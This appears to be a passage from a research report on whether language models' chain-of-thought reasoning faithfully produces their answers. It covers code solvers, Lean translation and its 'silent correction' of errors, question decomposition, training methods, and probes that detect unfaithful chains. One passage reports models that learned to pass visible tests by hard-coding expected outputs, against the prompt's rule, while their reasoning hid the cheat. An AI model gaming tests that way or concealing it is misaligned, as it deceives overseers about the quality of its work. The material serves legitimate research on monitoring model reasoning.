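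The chess experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer. After training with claim rewards, Qwen3-8B almost always chose the move with the highest win rate in its own analysis. It may have compared the moves and picked the best one, or it may have settled on a move first and then given that move the highest win rate. The win rates became more accurate during training, but this doesn't show which happened, because the model could estimate them accurately either way.

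A developer could combine a step grader with the CIR reward that Yu and colleagues tested, which encourages the answer to depend on the chain. But the model could still give an answer that doesn't follow from its steps. Preventing that requires something other than the model to compute the answer from those steps.

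## What does computing the answer with a solver guarantee?

A model that writes its own answer can write one that doesn't follow from its steps. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) removed that possibility by having a solver compute the answer. The model writes its chain as code, and a deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs it. The same code always gives the same answer, whatever the model would have answered on its own.

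### What the model does and what the solver does

Lyu and colleagues call the method Faithful CoT (chain of thought). In the first stage, translation, the model breaks the question into smaller questions and writes code that answers each one. In the second stage, problem solving, the solver runs the code.

Suppose there are 3 cars in a car park and 2 more arrive. To find how many there are now, the model writes something like this:

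```
# 1. How many cars are there at the start? (independent, support: "there are 3 cars")
cars_start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive? (independent, support: "2 more cars arrive")
cars_arriving = 2
# 3. How many cars are there now? (depends on 1 and 2)
cars_now = cars_start + cars_arriving
```

Python skips the lines that start with #, which give the sub-question, the earlier sub-questions it depends on, and the words in the problem that support it. The model specifies which two numbers to add but doesn't write their sum, 5. The Python interpreter computes it.

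Other tasks use other languages and solvers. In one family puzzle, Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter and Vincent is Dorothy's son, and the question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model writes the two relationships as logical expressions. The solver, a small inference engine with a fixed list of rules, applies the rule son@daughter = grandson (a daughter's son is a grandson) and returns "grandson". The test includes puzzles with up to ten such relationships, although the examples in the prompt have only two or three.

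Two other groups developed similar methods at about the same time, according to a post on the research blog DebugML. In both methods, program-aided language models (PAL) and program of thoughts, the model also writes its reasoning chain as a program, which an interpreter runs.

*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) gives the solver more of the work. The model only states the problem in a formal language, and the solver finds the steps. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, the model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and translates the clue that the blue book is to the right of the yellow one as blue_book > yellow_book. A constraint solver then searches for an order that fits all the clues. If the solver reports an error, the model revises its translation and tries again. On five sets of logic problems, this raised accuracy by an average of 18.4% over ordinary chain-of-thought.

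### Does the solver still improve accuracy?

With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, Lyu and colleagues' method did better than ordinary chain-of-thought on nine of ten tests. In the final version of the paper, the relative gain (the improvement as a share of the old score) was 6.3% on word problems and 21.4% on the family puzzles. The first version had reported a relative gain of 44% on the family puzzles, from 40.8% to 58.9%.

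The one exception was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Codex answered 63% correctly with the solver and 73.2% with ordinary chains of thought. It often made syntax errors in Datalog, the formal language for this test, which was probably rare in its training data. Lyu and colleagues point out that the hard part of these questions is often recalling the right facts. Once the model has recalled when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, comparing the dates is easy, so a solver adds little. Replacing Codex with GPT-4 raised the score on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, to 95%, but lowered the StrategyQA score to 54%, hardly better than guessing.

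Lyu and colleagues tested how much the solver contributed by having the model write its program as usual and then predict the result itself. The table compares this with the other methods, using scores from the first version of the paper. The third column of scores is calculated from the reported changes.

| Test | Answer only | Ordinary chain | Program, model predicts the result | Program, solver runs it |
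|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.7% | 63.1% | about 21% | 72.1% |
| Date Understanding | 49.0% | 59.9% | about 58% | 80.8% |
| CLUTRR (family puzzles) | 41.1% | 40.8% | about 40% | 58.9% |
| SayCan (planning for a kitchen robot) | 85.8% | 87.4% | about 92% | 89.3% |

On GSM8K, writing a program and then predicting the answer without the solver was hardly better than giving only an answer. An ordinary chain of thought contains intermediate results, such as 23 − 20 = 3, which the model can use in the next step. A program contains the operations but not their results, so the model has to work out everything at once when it predicts the answer. On SayCan, the answer is a list of actions that closely matches the steps in the chain, so the solver has little to compute.

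Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, found a similar pattern in later models. They had models turn word problems and logic questions into formal plans, then compared three ways of getting an answer from the plan: having the model answer at once, having it work through the plan step by step, or passing the plan to a solver. The solver did best in most settings.

Whether this advantage survives in current models is less clear. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, compared ordinary chains with Logic-LM on 200 problems from each of four logic tests:

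| Test | DeepSeek-R1, ordinary chain | DeepSeek-R1, Logic-LM | GPT-4o, ordinary chain | GPT-4o, Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 96.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 88.5% |
| ProofWriter | 72.5% | 89.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| FOLIO | 68.0% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 76.1% |
| LogicalDeduction | 84.0% | 88.7% | 72.0% | 86.0% |

The solver helped on three of the four tests but hurt performance on PrOntoQA, where the models already solved nearly everything without it. However, Wang and colleagues limited each response to 1,000 tokens, which is very short for a model like R1 that normally writes long chains of reasoning. In Cornish and Rogers' experiment, R1 solved all but one of the ordering puzzles without a solver, and LogicalDeduction contains the same kind of problem. The token limit may therefore explain much of the solver's advantage with R1.

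Both models are also old by late 2026 standards. Even in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% on PrOntoQA and 87.1% on ProofWriter with ordinary chain-of-thought. Small models can also now solve most of GSM8K without a solver. The accuracy gain Lyu and colleagues reported has therefore largely disappeared on easy problems, although an interpreter is still more reliable for long calculations. A solver's guarantee is now a stronger reason to use it than its accuracy.

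### What the guarantee covers

If q is the question, the model writes a chain c, and the solver S computes the answer a from it:

c = model(q)

a = S(c)

Computing the answer with a solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the code, because nothing else produces it. Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", but a solver follows an incorrect formulation just as exactly. The chain needs a correct formulation to be sound, but it is the real source of the answer either way.

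For example, suppose a problem asks how many apples there are in two boxes of two apples each, and the model writes:

```
boxes = 2
apples_per_box = 2
total = boxes + apples_per_box
```

The program returns the correct answer, 4, but it adds where it should multiply. The chain is faithful, because the addition did produce the answer, but it is flawed. Like the earlier "longer leg + 1" rule for the hypotenuse, it works only for some numbers. With three boxes, the program would return 5 instead of 6.

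Anyone with the code can discover this by changing one number and running the code again. This is harder with a chain of thought in ordinary language, because the model may reason differently about the new number.

The solver also rules out some inconsistencies in reasoning. In Jo's reading problem, the model silently dropped a minus sign. A program with the same first mistake would return −4 hours, so checking the final answer would reveal the error.

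As long as the solver works properly, α, the chance of a correct answer after a correct chain, becomes 1, because code that states and solves the problem correctly gives the correct answer. This eliminates cases like GPT-3.5's multiplications, where correct steps often led to a wrong product. The chance of a correct answer after a flawed chain, β, falls because the model can no longer correct a mistake without writing the correction into the code. But β doesn't fall to zero, since Tyrion's flawed face-mask solution, written as code, would still return the correct 12. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong program can easily return the right answer by luck.

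These gains also depend on the code running. When a model's plan for a multiple-choice question could not run, Sprague and colleagues' system guessed at random. A correct guess would count as a success for the solver method, although no chain of reasoning had produced it.

Lyu and colleagues read 100 wrong answers to GSM8K problems to study the faults in the translations. In 49, the model had asked a wrong sub-question, and in another 24, the sub-question was right but the code didn't answer it. Another 12 came from misunderstanding the problem. In one of these, Martin would lose 1.25 pounds a week by eating Cheerios for breakfast or gain 1.75 pounds a week by eating doughnuts, and the task was to find the difference in his weight between the two diets after five weeks. The program gave the loss and the gain the same sign, which leads to a difference of 2.5 pounds instead of the correct 15.

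A sample of wrong answers can't show how often a flawed program, like the one for the apples, produces a correct answer. To measure that, people have to check the chains behind correct answers, and the first version of the paper left evaluating the chains' correctness to future work.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the comments in the code, because the interpreter ignores them. A comment could describe multiplying the number of boxes by the number of apples in each while the next line adds them, and a person who read only the comments would misunderstand the calculation. Lyu and colleagues suggest that users without programming experience could find and correct mistakes through the comments, but those users are also the least able to notice when the code does something else.

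### Where the code comes from

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage "is still opaque". The code shows that the program added two numbers, but not why the model chose addition. All the doubts about ordinary chains of thought therefore apply to the translation. For example, a hint in the prompt could influence which program the model writes, without appearing in the code.

The model could also work out the answer first and write it into the program. In the simplest case, it writes "cars_now = 5" and leaves the solver nothing to compute. The answer still follows from the code, but the code doesn't show how the model reached it. A reader would notice that line, but would have much more trouble noticing that a model had recalled the answer 4 and then picked an operation on 2 and 2 that returns it.

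Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for a related form of cheating in formal logic, in which a model invents convenient premises that can make almost any conclusion provable. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and had them write both the formal premises and a proof in Lean, the proof language that VeriLogic also uses. They found no evidence that the models cheated systematically when they wrote the premises and the proof together. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, meaning that Lean found no errors in them. These results don't rule out ordinary translation mistakes, because a mistranslated premise can still compile.

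### When the translation repairs the mistake

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. In principle, it could check a model's chain of thought one step at a time. Another model would first have to translate each step into Lean (autoformalisation). A prover, a program or model that searches for proofs, would then try to prove the translated statement. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out that the translation is the weak step, because Lean can check whether a statement is well formed but not whether it expresses what its author meant.

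This matters most when a step is wrong, because a translator that turns a false step into a true statement hides the mistake that the check should find. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent correction and introduces a test to measure it.

The researchers started with 1,179 solutions that ProcessBench's experts had marked as free of errors. GPT-5.2 divided these into steps and recorded which earlier steps each one depended on. The researchers then excluded steps that only introduce notation, such as "let x = 5", which left 12,784 to check.

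GPT-5.2 then wrote a false version of each step, changing as little as possible and keeping the mistake plausible. On average, three language models judged that 97.8% of these changes made the step false. Human annotators checked 219 cases and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9% of them.

Eight translators turned the true and false steps into Lean. Four were small models trained specifically for the task (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters), and four were much larger general models (GPT-5.2, Qwen Plus, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). For each translation, a prover tried to prove both the statement and its negation. A faithful translator should turn a true step into a provable statement and its false counterpart into a refutable one.

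Cornish and colleagues combined three kinds of failure into one score. Let e be the share of true steps whose translation the prover refuted, s the share of false steps whose translation it proved, and f the share of all steps for which the translator produced no usable Lean statement. The score is

U = ½e + ½s + f

The halves are there because half of the steps in the test are true and half are false. U is an estimated lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations because the prover sometimes proves neither the statement nor its negation, and because a translation can change the meaning of a step without changing whether it is true. In an extreme case, a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score while discarding almost everything in the original.

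All four specialised translators often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel was the best at translating true steps and had the lowest U, but it also silently corrected false steps at the highest rate on the three harder problem sets. Anyone choosing a translator by its overall score would therefore pick the specialised model most likely to hide mistakes on hard problems. Cornish and colleagues think the silent corrections are probably a side effect of training, since developers train these models to produce correct Lean statements and seldom need them to preserve an error.

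The four general models had lower rates of silent correction than the specialised ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a lower U than Goedel on every set of problems. However, the general models were larger, and their prompt told them not to correct mistakes and included examples of false statements translated as written. Some of their advantage may come from that instruction.

Cornish and colleagues repeated the test on the specialised translators, this time using a simple program to introduce the mistakes, usually by changing a number or swapping an operator. The ranking of the four stayed the same. Goedel's share of provable translations rose by a further 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets, which they attribute to the mistakes being easier to spot and correct. But the program sometimes left a step true, as when it changed "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", so part of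 the rise may not be due to silent correction.

The printed examples show several ways for a mistake to disappear:

| False step | Translator | Lean statement | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun | 2 × 54 = 108 | The translator corrected the number. |
| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 | Kimina | The same claim, but x must be a whole number | No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. |
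| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus | The same equation, but n must be a whole number | Lean rounds whole-number division down, so both sides are 0. |
| The line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 | 12 = 12 | The statement no longer mentions the segment. |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | If change = amount paid + total cost, then change = amount paid + total cost | The conclusion is also an assumption. |

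The translator put in the correct value only in the first row. In the other rows, it kept the false number or formula but changed the surrounding statement to make it trivially true. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof would have no reason to doubt the original step.

A faulty translation can also lead the prover to reject a correct step. In one example, a correct step depended on a, b and c being the roots of a particular equation. Herald's translation left out that condition and allowed any complex numbers whose product is 1, so the prover refuted it with the values 1, −1 and −1.

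### Mistakes in real proofs

FaithformBench uses artificial mistakes, but silent correction also happens with students' own errors. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts checked a system's translations of students' proof steps into Lean. They judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%).

A common cause was the system's use of error messages. For instance, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and then multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't compile such a statement, so the system revised its translation until it compiled, which also repaired the student's mistake. Logic-LM revises its translations in a similar way. Such revision works well when the translator made the error, but it can hide an error in the original reasoning.

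Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, report that 19% of a leading translator's outputs on graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the original. Four kinds of change accounted for 94% of the cases that people labelled in a pilot study:

- reversing the order of "for every" and "there is"
- leaving out an assumption
- changing the conclusion to a more general one
- changing the type of a number or function, as Kimina did

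A mistake in translating a sentence into Lean can turn "every person has a mother" into "one person is everyone's mother". Both statements are well formed, so Lean reports no error for either.

Even the reference translations that researchers use to test these systems can be wrong. *Ground False* checked the formal statements in several mathematics benchmarks and found that between 4.8% and 60% were unfaithful, depending on the benchmark. In *ProofGate*, all 635 proofs from two leading provers passed Lean's check, but an automatic comparison of meaning flagged 15.2% of one prover's items on a standard test as misaligned with the original problem. That comparison relies on text similarity, so it is only a rough guide, although its result was close to the rate that experts had found in another study.

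### Where solvers work in late 2026

Proof assistants have been most successful in research mathematics, though the work can be slow. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a single statement about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took 11 years because people first had to build all the supporting definitions and lemmas. AI has made such projects much faster. People took a year and a half to formalise the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers, while an AI-assisted project formalised a more precise version in three weeks.

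Translation is a smaller problem for a single theorem than for a chain of thought. Mathematicians can carefully read the theorem's formal statement and definitions, and Lean checks the proof, however long it is. Checking a chain of thought step by step requires a new translation for every step, and no one is likely to read them all.

Other researchers try to make solvers more tolerant of translation errors. A strict solver can't give a useful answer if the translated facts contradict each other. Wang and colleagues therefore give each fact φ a weight:

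w(φ) = exp(−H(φ))

H measures how uncertain the model was when it wrote the fact, so a fact written with less uncertainty gets a higher weight. When the facts conflict, the solver keeps the consistent set with the highest total weight.

Suppose the translation contains "Anne is happy" with a weight of 0.9, "happy people are kind" with 0.8, and "Anne is not kind" with 0.4. These three statements can't all be true. Dropping the last one leaves the highest total weight, 1.7, so the solver drops it and outputs that Anne is kind.

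If the facts allow more than one answer, the solver searches for a missing fact that would settle the question. The model then judges whether that fact follows from the problem or from common sense. With DeepSeek-R1, the method scored 98.9% on ProofWriter, compared with 89% for Logic-LM. It made little difference on FOLIO, where it gained two points with R1 and lost about one with GPT-4o.

The tolerance weakens the guarantee. The answer still follows from the facts the solver used, but the model's confidence partly determines which facts those are. If the model assigned high confidence to a wrong translation and low confidence to a correct one, the solver would drop the correct one. When the translation is badly garbled, the system uses an ordinary chain of thought instead of the solver, and the answer has no guarantee.

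Legal questions are harder still because the text often leaves things unsaid. *Know Your Limits* tested models on questions about real contracts. The models were most accurate when they did the formal reasoning themselves, but they frequently relied on assumptions that weren't in the contract. When a solver did the reasoning, it accepted only what followed from the translated text and gave more cautious answers. Some of the models' assumptions may have been reasonable, since people also read contracts with background knowledge. A solver can use that knowledge only if someone writes it down, which at least lets a reader dispute it.

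Many questions have no agreed formal language. Sprague and colleagues give the example of a commonsense question about where on a river one can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. They place murder mysteries between such questions and those that are easily formalized. A rule that the murderer had a motive, the means and an opportunity is easy to write, and a solver can apply it without error. But a model still has to read the story and judge whether an old quarrel amounts to a motive, and the solver will use that judgment whether or not it is right.

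## Can reasoning in ordinary language be made faithful?

When no solver can handle a question, the model has to write its steps in ordinary language and work out the answer from them itself. Information can then reach the answer through those steps or directly from the question. The methods in this section block or weaken the direct route so that the answer has to come from the steps.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the direct route from question to answer in Llama 3.1 8B. They read 50 chains from each of six tests and found that flawed chains ended in a correct answer 7 times on ProofWriter and 17 times on PrOntoQA, or 33% and 39% of the correct answers. These chains tended to lack a fact given in the puzzle, such as "Gary is quiet". Li and colleagues then estimated how strongly each statement in the question affected the answer, and the missing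 facts were often among the most influential. The model had apparently left them out of its reasoning but taken them directly from the question when it answered.

Their remedy is to put those facts into the chain. The model answers once, a program finds the statements that most influenced the answer, and the model writes new chains with these statements as hints. Accuracy was 63% on ProofWriter and 95% on PrOntoQA, compared with 60.6% and 93.2% for a majority vote over ordinary chains. However, the model can still reach an answer directly, without relying on the chain.

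### Hiding the question from the model that reasons

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, closed most of that route by splitting the work between several models. They built on an earlier method called *Selection-Inference* (2022). Their system needs a question and a list of statements that contains the necessary facts, and it works as follows:

1. A selection model reads the question and picks statements from the list by number, so it can't invent one.
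2. An inference model sees only the selected statements, not the question, and writes what follows from them.
3. A third model, the halter, judges whether the new statement is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the statement joins the list and the process repeats.
4. Once it is enough, the halter receives the final statement and the answer options, without the question, and picks the closest match.

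One question is what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model picks the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. The inference model infers that an airport runway is a pathway for airplanes. The selection model then adds the statement that congestion usually falls as the number of pathways rises, and the inference model infers that more runways usually mean less congestion. The halter can choose the answer "increasing the number of runways at the airport" based on this last sentence alone.

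The system answered 88.1% of ProofWriter questions correctly when it searched over alternative chains of reasoning. A model of the same size that wrote a proof and an answer in a single pass got 65.4% right, so the restrictions did not reduce accuracy in this case.

To check whether the answers depended on the statements, Creswell and Shanahan replaced the statements with ones from an unrelated science question. The model that answers in one go still got 30% right, while their system, without the search, got 9.4%. This gap overstates the difference in how much the two depend on the statements, because their system can reply "Unknown", while a model that always picks one of four options will be right about 25% of the time by guessing.

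In a more informative test, on ProofWriter, the researchers removed the facts and left only the rules. The one-go model's accuracy fell by just 4 points, to 61.2%, while their system's fell by 49 points, to 29.5%. The system replied "Unknown" to 69.7% of these questions, so nearly all the answers it still gave were correct. Some questions must therefore have been answerable from the rules alone.

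The design guarantees that every premise comes from the list or from an earlier step, but not that the steps are correct, as Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge. If the selection model picks two unrelated statements, the inference model may draw a nonsensical conclusion from them, and the halter will base its answer on that conclusion. The selection model also receives the question, so it could reach an answer first and then pick premises that lead to it.

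### Answering sub-questions separately

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, applied a similar restriction to questions that come without a list of facts. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes two sub-questions, one about each band. It answers each in a fresh conversation that doesn't contain the original question, giving 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. It then receives the original question with these answers and replies "yes".

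The researchers compared this with ordinary chains and a version in which the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in a single conversation. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests and measured faithfulness by editing the chains and planting hints.

| | Ordinary chain | Sub-questions, one conversation | Sub-questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
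| Answer changes after someone inserts a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate conversations made the answer depend far more on the written steps and less on the user's suggestion. But they also removed most of the accuracy gain from reasoning, since the same model got 79.7% right with no steps at all. Accuracy fell partly because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own. The suggestion still had some effect, probably because the last step includes the original question.

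The model was a relative of Claude 1.3, so the size of the trade-off may be different in current models. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to decompose questions might reduce the trade-off.

### What happens when a step is wrong

Suppose the model wrongly writes that The Shins formed in 2006. If it can answer without relying on its chain of thought, it may still say "yes", because it has learned, if only vaguely, which band is older. If it has to rely on the chain, it will answer "no". The reasoning contains the same error in both cases, but only the second produces a wrong answer that someone could notice.

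The same thing happens over many questions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chains, 800 are sound, and a sound chain leads to the correct answer 95% of the time (α = 0.95). A flawed chain still ends in the correct answer 60% of the time (β = 0.6) if the model often bypasses its chain, but only 10% of the time (β = 0.1) if the model has to follow it.

| | Model can bypass its chain (β = 0.6) | Model has to follow its chain (β = 0.1) |
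|---|---|---|
| Sound chain, correct answer | 760 | 760 |
| Sound chain, wrong answer | 40 | 40 |
| Flawed chain, correct answer | 120 | 20 |
| Flawed chain, wrong answer | 80 | 180 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 78% |
| Trace error | 14% | 3% |

Trace error falls from 14% to 3%, although no chain improves. Both models write 200 flawed chains, but the second gives 100 more wrong answers because it follows its chains more closely. It might offset some of this loss, because a model that follows its chain closely should also make fewer mistakes after a sound one.

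This trade is better for a developer who has the correct answers than for a user who doesn't. The user gets more wrong answers, although the chain shows where each went wrong. For the developer, the answer filter now removes 180 of the 200 flawed chains instead of 80, and the gap between α and β, which drives reinforcement learning towards sound chains, grows from 0.35 to 0.85. A false rule that happens to give the right answer still passes the filter.

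### Teaching a model to follow wrong steps

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, trained models to behave like the one in the right-hand column. They had found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they replaced its reasoning chain with one that supported a different answer. On word problems, GPT-4 often kept its answer because it treated the altered steps as wrong and continued with correct ones.

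Their method, FRODO, uses two small models. One writes the chain, and its training favours correct chains over irrelevant ones and over altered ones that lead elsewhere. The other reads the question and the chain and gives the answer. Its training combines three penalties:

L₁ = −log P(correct answer | question, correct chain)

L₂ = −log P(other answer | question, altered chain)

L₃ = max(0, 1 − (h₁ − h₂))

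The first is ordinary training on correct answers. The second teaches the model to give the answer that an altered chain supports, even though that answer is wrong. If the question is whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, for instance, a chain that makes Vulcan a sea god should lead to "yes". In the third, h₁ and h₂ are the model's scores for the correct answer after the correct chain and after the altered one. The penalty disappears once h₁ is at least 1 higher. (The published formula has a plus sign before the difference, which would reward the opposite, but the accompanying text describes this version.)

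With models of 770 million parameters, FRODO averaged 71.6% on four question-answering tests, compared with 66.6% for ordinary fine-tuning on chains. Paul and colleagues also measured how much the models relied on the chain by altering it and recording the drop in accuracy. On StrategyQA, a yes-or-no test, accuracy dropped 39.9 points with FRODO and 32.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. They call this measure robustness, although a higher score means that the model gives more wrong answers after wrong steps.

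Training the model that writes the reasoning chains to prefer correct ones improved the chains only slightly. In a manual check of 100 chains, the share of relevant ones rose from 74% to 77% on one test and from 54% to 59% on another. Invalid steps made up 40% of the remaining errors. The "correct" chains in the training data came from GPT-3.5 and had been checked only for a correct final answer, so some of them were probably flawed.

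### Controlling what reinforcement learning reinforces

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, state the shared idea most precisely. Let P be the prompt, C the chain and A the answer. A faithful chain has to meet three conditions:

- Sufficiency: the chain settles the answer, so the uncertainty that remains about A once C is known, H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness: the prompt adds almost nothing once C is known, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the information that P and A still share.
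- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a chain is sufficient but not necessary if a hint supplied the answer and the model then wrote a full derivation. The SR score described earlier roughly corresponds to sufficiency, and the CIR score to necessity. Completeness concerns what the chain left out.

To measure the last two conditions, Jia and colleagues calculate how much a tiny change in each token's internal representation would affect the model's loss on its answer. They call this gₜ for token t and add it up:

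prompt share = (sum of gₜ over the prompt) / (sum over all tokens)

chain share = (sum of gₜ over the chain) / (sum over all tokens)

A high prompt share suggests a shortcut, and a high chain share suggests that the answer depends on the written steps. These measures were checked on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54.3% of the time. Both shares ranked Qwen as more faithful. A more obvious measure, which hides the chain and records how far the answer shifts, wrongly ranked DeepSeek as more faithful. With only two models, however, any measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck.

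They also tried four changes to reinforcement learning, and CoT Gradient worked most consistently. The model attempts problems and earns rewards as usual. Normally, every position in the text contributes to updating the model's parameters. CoT Gradient keeps only the contributions from the chain of thought, so training can't directly strengthen a habit of answering from the prompt instead of the chain.

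In one experiment, a small model learned arithmetic from problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. During ordinary training, the model increasingly copied the guess and seldom mentioned it. All four changes made the model mention the guess much more often. CoT Gradient also made the model clearly more accurate when the guess was wrong, which means the model relied on the guess less.

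In the other two experiments, the chains revealed more, but there was no such improvement. In the first, models had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing tests that they could see. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, so they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. This happened under every training method. After ordinary training, the chains described generic debugging and almost never revealed the table. After CoT Gradient, they usually contained it, so a reader could catch the cheating, although the code was no better. In one printed example, the table appears in the chain as a "corrected version" of the code, even though the prompt had forbidden such tables.

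In the second experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only afterwards. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy, and both models followed the wrong hints about equally often. But with ordinary training, the model mentioned the hints less and less, while with CoT Gradient, the hinted value appeared in about 90% of the chains of thought where the model followed the hint.

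### Reading the model's internal states

Even if a chain of thought can't be made faithful, it might be possible to detect when it is unfaithful. Several groups tried this in 2026 with probes, small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

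The highest scores come from tasks that are easier than detecting unfaithfulness. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that scored 0.95 on one small model and between 0.72 and 0.85 on four others. But the probe predicts whether the final answer is wrong, so a flawed chain with a correct answer counts as a success. They conclude that models detect their own errors and hide them. Part of their evidence is that a classifier given only the text of the first step scored 0.59, against 0.79 for the probe. But that classifier used only word frequencies, and a stronger text classifier might have scored higher.

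The signal also did little to improve answers. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to choose among 12 solutions to each problem, accuracy was 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Prompting the model to revise the solutions that the probe flagged didn't help, nor did editing the internal states directly.

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, score a chain of reasoning by combining the model's internal state at the end of the chain with how its uncertainty about the answer changes along the way. Their score reached 0.79 to 0.90 on mathematics solutions from ProcessBench, where experts had marked wrong steps, but only 0.54 to 0.60 on logic questions with human labels for faithfulness. They say they are targeting valid, well-supported reasoning, not whether the chain caused the answer.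 In this report's terms, their score detects flawed chains fairly well but unfaithful ones poorly.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, explain why overall scores can mislead. They used 1,303 chains from FaithCoT-Bench, 340 of which people had labelled unfaithful. Because 69% of the unfaithful chains had a wrong answer, predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of about 0.70, which matched or beat every purpose-built measure they tried. A common measure that deletes steps one at a time scored 0.35, worse than guessing, probably because a model that has really solved a problem can redo a missing step.

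Among correct answers, which matter most here, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 by reading the chains, better than the measures. Probes gave mixed results. They could pick out unfaithful chains among a Llama model's wrong answers and a Qwen model's correct answers, but what they learned from one group didn't carry over to the other. The labels are also uncertain, because people can't see a model's computation.

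Labels from experiments avoid that problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered steps in reasoning chains by Gemma 2 9B and recorded whether the model bypassed the error or carried it forward, which is the right question to test. In a sample balanced between outcomes, probes predicted the outcome modestly better than always guessing the most common one, by 13 to 29 percentage points.

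Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use a probe during training. They stop a chain after each step and make the model answer at once. Every step after the first point where the answer is correct counts as "theater". They train a probe to recognise these steps, then use reinforcement learning that gives no reward to attempts full of them. On programming problems, the share of chains that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. Because the model might have learned to evade the probe, they also had GPT-4.1 judge the chains independently, and the share it rated faithful rose from 49% to 73%.

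The effect on accuracy was less clear. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83% on school-level word problems. In programming, the main results table shows a rise from 30% to 37%, but these are the best scores reached during training. The finished model solved 18.3% of the test problems, compared with 21.4% after ordinary training, a difference of four problems out of 131.

Steps after the answer becomes available aren't always padding. A model that works out how many apples the cafeteria has and then checks the sum would lose credit for the check. If the model can already answer from the question alone, nearly the whole derivation counts as theater, even if a reader needs it to verify the answer. The method also doesn't examine the steps before the answer becomes available, so a short invalid proof can pass, as Parekh and Goyal note.
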